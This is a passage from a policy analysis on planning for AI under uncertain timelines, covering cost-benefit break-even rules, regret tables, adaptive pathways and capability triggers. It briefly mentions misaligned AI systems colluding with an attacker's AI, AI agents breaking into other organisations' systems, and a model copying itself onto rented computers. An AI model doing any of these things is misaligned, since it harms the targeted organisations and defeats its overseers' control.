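Resilience works best against people who misuse AI. The AI Futures Project argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that resilience offers little protection if both sides' AI systems are misaligned, because the defender's AI might then cooperate with the attacker's.

### Refusing to forecast still involves a guess

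The AI Futures Project also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor separate "speculative" risks, which further research might show were zero all along, from other risks. By this test, catastrophic misalignment and an asteroid that might be on course for Earth are speculative risks, but nuclear war is not. The group replies that forecasters can't agree about nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. There is also no precise model of how AI might erode social trust, a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously. A standard strict enough to exclude AI catastrophe would also exclude many risks that governments already plan for.

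The usual example is military planning, which Sarma and colleagues recommend as a model because planners don't wait for agreed probabilities. The comparison is fair, but it supports only some AI policies. People generally expect a better reason for halting an industry than for writing a contingency plan, because a halt costs far more.

The strongest reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. A reader of their first essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Kapoor also co-wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which predicts that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029 unless strong AGI arrives first. Officials who follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice are therefore relying on forecasts, as are those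 who follow Kokotajlo's.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The AI Futures Project recalls early March 2020, when some commentators saw the coronavirus spreading exponentially and expected a pandemic, while others thought such disasters too rare to assume one was coming. By the time the doubters could be sure, it was too late to prepare. The Project admits that it could have chosen a false alarm instead, such as the panic over Halley's comet in 1910. One example can't show how often such warnings are right, but this one does show that being unsure whether something is dangerous is a poor reason to act as if it were safe.

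This reply has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to build defences now, than against people who would do nothing. It matters more for restrictions, which would take years to prepare. In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI company employees asked Washington for tools to pace AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. They admitted that it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress. Neither their request nor *Radical Optionality*, a proposal to build up governments' ability to act later, depends on an agreed probability. The proposal requires only a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years.

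### When the exact probability matters

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, in any unit, and a measure that costs 1 would cut that loss by a fifth. If the catastrophe has probability p, the measure saves 20p on average, so it is worth buying when 20p is more than 1, or when p is above 5%. In general, a measure with cost C that cuts a loss L by a fraction r pays when

p > C / (r × L)

| Forecaster's probability | Average saving | Saving minus cost | Buy the measure? |
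|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | −0.8 | No |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | Break-even |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 60% | 12 | 11 | Yes |

Forecasters whose estimates range from 10% to 60% should all support this measure, so resolving their disagreement would not change the decision. Estimates of 1% and 20% are closer together, but the break-even point lies between them, so the decision depends on which is right.

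Even then, more research may not be worth waiting for. Suppose an official thinks the 1% and 20% forecasters are equally likely to be right. The average forecast is 10.5%, and adopting the measure brings an expected net gain of 1.1. If the official could first learn who was right, they would adopt it only in the 20% case, and would gain 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. Knowing who is right is therefore worth 0.4, the difference between the two averages. A study that cost more than that, or delayed the measure long enough to lose that much of its benefit, would leave the government worse off than acting now.

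The official doesn't need to assume that the two forecasts are equally likely, an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor could say has no basis. The measure is worth taking as long as the higher forecast has more than about a 21% chance of being right.

Disagreement over how well a measure works can matter more than disagreement over the danger. Someone who gives catastrophe a 60% chance but thinks the measure would cut the loss by only 1% expects it to save 0.6% of that loss. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance but thinks the measure would cut the loss by a fifth expects it to save 2%. If the measure's cost falls between those amounts, the first person should reject it and the second should support it.

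### When the costs are disputed as well

Many people argue that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators would have to improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, they write, a government that prepared in the 2020s would still have useful technical staff and testing facilities.

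Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to present ones. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over small ones, discourage open models and stop people from using AI for defence. They could also deter research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues think officials can easily give these drawbacks too little weight because they are spread out and slow to appear. But regulated companies have strong reasons to point them out, so officials are unlikely to overlook all of them.

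The break-even rule shows how much this dispute matters. In the invented figures below, each measure reduces a loss of 100 by a fifth.

| Measure | Direct cost | Other effects | Net cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing staff | 1 | 0.6 saved, because the staff are useful anyway | 0.4 | 2% |
| Licences for new models | 1 | 3 lost in competition and research | 4 | 20% |
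| A long halt to AI research | 4 | 6 lost in delayed benefits | 10 | 50% |

Forecasters who put the odds of catastrophe between 10% and 60% all support the testing staff but disagree about the licences and the halt. If they came to believe that the hidden cost of licences was 0.5 instead of 3, the break-even point would fall to 7.5% and they would all support licences too. Studying the costs would therefore do more to settle the disagreement about licences than studying the odds of catastrophe.

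The claim that overpreparing has little downside is therefore strong for the evaluation and monitoring that Sarma and colleagues recommend, but much weaker for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, which Lifland wants. Lifland expects that a pause would reduce the danger much more than testing staff would, and a larger reduction lowers the break-even probability. If the halt in the table cut the loss by half instead of a fifth, it would be worthwhile at probabilities above 20%. Forecasters who put the probability at 10% and 60% would still disagree about a halt, so anyone proposing one has to defend their probability estimate as well as the plan.

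### A large enough loss can seem to justify anything

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The break-even rule has the same problem if the loss includes everyone who might ever live. If the loss rises from 100 to 100 billion, the measure that costs 1 is worth taking at any probability above 5 in 100 billion. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero, so the rule would justify almost any measure that might help.

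When the probability of extinction is very small, nobody can tell whether a measure raises or lowers it. A ban on AI research might prevent extinction, or it might stop people from developing a technology that would have prevented extinction from another cause. Because the losses are so large, a slight change of opinion about which is more likely reverses the answer, so governments can't use this argument to choose a policy.

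The objection is much weaker when the probability is a few percent and the loss is finite. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would imply drastic action, but a 1% risk is not tiny by the standards of public policy. Many countries build defences against floods that have a 1% chance in any year. The main difficulty is that AI forecasters have nothing like the river records that engineers use to estimate flood risk.

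Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that people can defend every additional safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. If the loss is finite, the rule does limit how many measures are justified, provided each new one is weighed against the loss that remains after the earlier ones. Suppose each measure costs 1 and cuts the remaining loss by a fifth. After a government has bought ten, a loss of 100 has shrunk to about 11. An eleventh would save at most about 2.1, so it would need a catastrophe probability of about 47% to be worthwhile, compared with 5% for the first.

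### Restricting people on a contested estimate

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test and still be wrong to impose. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open models has to justify the ban to the people who lose access to them. A forecast of 10% risk is a weak justification if other competent forecasters said 0.1% and neither group can show how it got its number. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this concern explains why some academics opposed California's AI safety bill despite having no financial interest in it.

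The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against biased AI, another of Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns, would pass the same test, since beliefs about bias are also controversial. Applied strictly, the principle would block much ordinary regulation. It also accounts only for the people a rule restricts. Someone who never agreed to live with the risks of superintelligence can reasonably object to a company building it, and a government that does nothing favors the company over that person.

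Public opinion somewhat strengthens the case for restrictions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and people who want a slower pace may not support a particular law. Majority support also can't fully answer an objection that exists partly to protect minorities. But the polls make it hard to claim that only a small group of forecasters wants a slowdown.

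Kapoor and Narayanan have since offered a more practical test. They consider a policy more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, the more it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They cite the US government's attempts to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and online banking now depends on encryption.

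An emergency order banning open models to stop terrorists from misusing them would do all three. A law requiring companies to contain their own most capable models would be easier to defend, because Congress would have debated it and the company that builds a model is directly responsible if the model escapes. The law would also no longer be purely precautionary, because in 2026 AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other organisations' computer systems.

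## How can a plan hold up when the forecast is wrong?

A plan is safer to rely on if it works for more than one arrival date. Flood engineers and defence planners have long written such plans, because they often have to build things before anyone can agree on the odds. Their methods suit AI fairly well, but most assume that people will have time to notice a change and respond, which may not be true with AI.

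### Comparing plans by regret

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes robust decision making. This method starts with a proposed plan, whereas planners usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the plan that does best if the forecast is right. An analyst simulates how the plan would do in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying everything that people disagree about, and then looks for what the futures in which it fails have in common. An AI plan might fail, for example, when progress is fast and inspectors take more than a year to train. The planners change the plan to fix that weakness and repeat the test until the remaining weaknesses are acceptable or too expensive to fix. They can wait until then to ask how likely those bad futures are, which is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive.

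One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best available plan for that future. The costs below are invented. "Act now" means imposing strict limits on AI development immediately. The staged plan means hiring testers and drafting the limits now, but imposing them only if AI passes an agreed level.

| Plan | Cost if AI is fast | Cost if AI is slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
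|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged plan | 35 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The staged plan isn't the cheapest in either world, but it has the smallest largest regret because it is never far from the cheapest.

That result depends on how quickly the government can impose the limits. Suppose the staged plan's loss in the fast world is 20 if the limits arrive on time, plus 5 for each month they are late. The 35 in the table then corresponds to a three-month delay. With a four-month delay, the staged plan would be no better than acting now, and with a five-month delay it would be worse. Acting now would also be the best choice if its loss in the slow world were less than 15, for example because the limits barely affected ordinary products. Waiting would be the best choice only if the loss from being caught unprepared were less than 35.

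Regret leaves out probabilities. This helps when people can't agree on them, but it also discards information. If p is the chance of fast AI, the expected loss is 20 for acting now, 100p for waiting and 5 + 30p for the staged plan. The staged plan has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 7% and 50%, so people can disagree widely about p and still choose the same plan, as with the break-even rule for a single measure. But the AI Futures Project's November forecast gives better than even odds that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and on these figures someone who trusts that forecast should act now.

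Another flaw in the method is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which plan ranks first. Suppose someone adds an immediate halt to all frontier training, which costs 5 in the fast world and 60 in the slow one. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody using this method would choose it. But it lowers the best possible cost in the fast world from 20 to 5. This raises the staged plan's largest regret to 30, while that of acting now stays at 20, so acting now ranks first. Planners should check whether their ranking changes when they add or remove options.

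AI policy also lacks a good model for simulating possible futures. The AI Futures Project's model could supply a range of dates, but nobody has a tested model of how companies or China would respond to a new law.

### Adaptive pathways

A staged plan needs rules for moving from one stage to the next. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, who work on Dutch water policy, explain how to write them in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). For each measure, planners work out the conditions in which it would no longer be good enough, what could replace it, and how long the replacement would take to prepare. They draw the results as routes on a kind of metro map, which shows which early choices keep many later routes open and which close them off. They then decide what to monitor and choose a trigger for each change of route.

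Suppose a dike can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, the sea rises by one centimetre a year, and raising the dike takes ten years. Work should begin when the sea has risen 40 centimetres. Engineers don't have to predict which year that will be, but they still need a shorter forecast of how fast the sea will rise during the ten years of building.

A pathway for AI might begin with incident reports and staff who test models, move to licences if models reach a certain level of ability, and then move to limits on the computing power companies use for research. The early steps should keep the later ones possible. A government can't limit computing power if it doesn't know where the chips are, so it would have to start tracking them well before it was sure it wanted a limit.

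### RAND's advice to planners

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives, and match each group to the evidence that should prompt it.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Technical staff in government, model testing, tracking AI progress, international forums | Now, whatever the date |
| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously |
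| Security measures against dangerous abilities | When tests demonstrate the ability, even before release |
| Help for displaced workers | When job losses appear |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Only if AGI is likely to come soon |

Security measures need to be in place before a product launches, because a model that can help design a pathogen is worrying as soon as it exists inside a company. Officials therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. Governments can wait for evidence of job losses before helping workers, but they need to set up the system for delivering that help in advance. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining would take years of legislation, so a government that did nothing until people lost their jobs would have no system ready to help them.

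This advice is sensible, but "whatever the date" overstates it, because Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest forecasts. They also think it matters little in practice whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That is reasonable for deciding whether to hire technical staff, but wrong for deciding whether to start on a law that takes eighteen months to pass.

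Sarma and colleagues want their two triggers to prompt a review rather than an automatic response. The triggers are AI that completes software projects of several weeks alone and the automation of more than half of AI research. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI crosses one. A review is safer to trigger than a ban, but it adds a step before anyone acts, so it has to begin earlier.

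### Have the triggers been met?

By late 2026, OpenAI and METR had published enough to check both triggers, but the answer depends on which figures one uses.

On the evidence so far, AI agents are a long way from completing software projects that take several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it also disclosed that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), show agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished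 model.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI measured on its own researchers' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. If the trigger of "several weeks" means at least two forty-hour weeks, the benchmark estimate is 1.6 doublings short of it and OpenAI's figure is 8.6 doublings short. With a doubling every four months, the benchmark estimate would reach the trigger around March 2027 and OpenAI's figure would reach it in the second half of 2029. Naam thinks the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks is growing more slowly than that.

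Critics replied that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Naam's fairest comparison, which uses the same models on both sides, still gives a ratio of 33, or five doublings. The internal figure is probably the better guide for RAND's trigger, because the trigger concerns whole projects and benchmarks are mostly tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

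METR's newest tests show the same unevenness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. They warn in the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), coding continued to improve exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

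The other trigger, automation of more than half of AI research, is even harder to check because Sarma and colleagues did not say half of what. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day that its research staff worked, so they were doing about 76% of the research measured in working time (3.1 ÷ 4.1). But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still set priorities and judged the results, so the share was far below half if measured by decisions. Anyone who adopts a trigger like this should specify the unit, the required success rate and who decides whether AI has met it.

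Forecasters did reassess their dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues said in April that the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its dates every quarter, but Lifland and colleagues published an extra update five days after METR's report on Anthropic. There is little sign that any government formally revisited its assumptions because one of these measures had moved. RAND's triggers are only suggestions, so they did not require governments to do so.

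### Why a trigger has to come early

Laws take time, and AI keeps improving while legislators work. Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI reaches some feared time horizon. It has to start when AI reaches

feared horizon × 2^(−months needed ÷ doubling time in months)

If the law takes 18 months and the horizon doubles every 4 months, the horizon will double 4.5 times in the meantime. Since 2^4.5 is about 23, the trigger has to be set at about 1/23 of the horizon the government fears. The table gives the trigger for a feared horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

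| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95 hours | 101 hours | 119 hours |
| 18 months | 7 hours | 10 hours | 27 hours |
| 36 months | 19 minutes | 38 minutes | 4.5 hours |

The last row is realistic. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*. The first two columns use the doubling times that Kokotajlo and Lifland favoured in April. These differ by half a month, which moves the 18-month trigger from 7 hours to 10.

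A legislature that followed this rule would have to act when AI could do about a day's work, because of what AI might do a year and a half later. Many legislators would call that speculation, and they could be right, since progress could stall after the trigger and the danger might never come. Progress could also speed up. If the doubling time fell to two months just after the trigger, AI would reach the feared level in nine months, halfway through the legislative process.

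Measurement adds further error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. That is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling every four months the trigger could come almost five months early or late. METR has also corrected its own figures. In March, a researcher there explained that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons, at a 50% success rate, by up to 20%, and that modelling choices matter more as models master most of the available tasks (METR, 2026).

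Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth in the early years could thus be a poor guide to later growth. This matters less for a trigger at 7 hours, because above half an hour difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

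The best remedy is to shorten the response. If a legislature spends 15 of the 18 months debating and passing the law in advance, with limits that stay dormant until the trigger, only three months of work remain. It can then set the trigger at 95 hours instead of 7, when the evidence will be much stronger. But officials would hold powers they might never need and could misuse. An expiry date would reduce that danger, though the legislature would have to keep the law from lapsing before it was needed.

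### Preparing abilities instead of predicting events

A government can also plan by asking what it must be able to do in a crisis, rather than which crisis is most likely. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They object that British risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below about 1 in 100,000, which would exclude many new AI dangers. They think it is easier to take an example, such as a model that copies itself onto rented computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power could be used to stop it.

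Mengesha and colleagues wrote 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to make the scenarios differ as much as possible. They then listed 65 abilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each ability in each scenario, they asked whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it, and they rated its effectiveness and side effects.

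The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 abilities. A government could improvise just one of them. Mengesha and colleagues ranked the abilities in several ways, such as by avoiding side effects or insuring against the worst cases, and most gave nearly the same order. Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the most useful in nearly every ranking. If that held up in a full study, a government could begin preparing before it had settled how much risk to accept. The order changed when they counted only abilities that could alter the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model in use.

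Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once, with no substitutes. If each had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 54% of the time. A government with most of the necessary abilities might therefore still fail.

These results are very tentative. The team rated the abilities itself, with at most two people rating each one. The choice of scenarios also matters, because each one counts equally. Of 15 scenarios that American officials once used for a similar exercise, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of abilities was heavily weighted toward it. Mengesha and colleagues call an ability "no-regret" if it helps in many scenarios without backfiring, but all their scenarios are crises. If AI progresses slowly and no crisis comes, some preparation will be wasted.

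The cheapest suggestions from AI scenario forecasts are probably worth following even if the forecasts are wrong. Governments could name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis and check that it has working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. During the 2007–08 financial crisis and Covid-19, officials built such networks after the crises had started. Scenario planning doesn't specify when to make more expensive preparations, so a government would still need triggers for those.

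### Thresholds already in force

Some rules already contain triggers. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This rule depends on a forecast that models trained with more computing power will be more dangerous. California's law on frontier models uses a figure ten times as high, so legislators didn't find an obvious natural boundary.

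A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. CFG cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms make training about three times as efficient. Over two years, the first trend would make the largest training runs 16 to 25 times bigger, so more models would cross the threshold. The second would let a developer just below the threshold build a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computing power. The threshold can therefore become both too low for ordinary models and too high for unusually efficient ones. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission change the threshold without a new law, designate a model below it, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it is safe.

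Company safety frameworks use thresholds based on what AI can do, which is more closely tied to the danger but harder to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds is "dramatic" acceleration of AI research. Cotra explains that this threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, the threshold depends partly on a forecast. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company has already met it.

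METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so informed people can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2 times. Even people who saw the evidence Anthropic redacted were unsure, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. More data may settle the matter, but by then the acceleration could be much greater.

One of OpenAI's thresholds worked quickly. On 7 August, the company had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have hacking abilities that its framework defines as critical, but it moved work on the model into more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI found that researchers offset about 85% of that fall by moving computing power to other models. Those figures imply that the total fell by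 only about 2%. The restriction may well have made Astra safer, which was its purpose, but it hardly slowed the company's research. A government that wants to slow research should limit total computing power, not the computing power used for one model.

### Where triggers fail

Companies can game a trigger. A developer can stop training just below a computing threshold, then improve the model by letting it reason for longer when people use it. If the trigger is a test score, the company may avoid running the test or argue that the result was a fluke. This is a strong reason to have an outside party do the measuring, with access to the company's unreleased models.

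The people in charge can also move a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's framework now makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify, according to Mengesha and colleagues. There is a decent argument for that condition, since a pause by one company achieves little once its rivals catch up. But it also means that crossing a threshold no longer determines what the company will do. Some changes are clearly improvements, such as METR's revision of its collection of tasks, though a law with a trigger at 7 hours would need to specify which version applies. It is probably better to allow changes but require an outside body to approve them before AI gets near the threshold.

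Evaluators may notice the change too late. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 55% over eleven weeks. Faster, rougher measurements would help but would produce more false alarms.

Using several indicators can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose two independent indicators each catch 80% of real dangers and each give a false alarm 10% of the time. If either one is enough to trigger a response, the government catches 96% of dangers but has false alarms 19% of the time. If it requires both, it catches only 64%, with false alarms 1% of the time. A government could therefore hold a review when either indicator crosses its threshold and impose expensive restrictions only when both do. Real indicators would do less well, because many rely on the same benchmarks and would tend to be wrong together.

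Finally, some choices can't be staged. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies, so a trigger that comes a month later can apply only to the next model. Chips sold before a tracking system exists may be impossible to find afterwards. Governments can prepare for a treaty in stages, but at some point each has to sign or refuse. In such cases the staged plan in the regret table isn't available, and officials have to choose between acting and waiting. Using the table's figures, acting has the lower average regret if the chance of fast AI is above 20%, so officials have to judge whether it is that likely.
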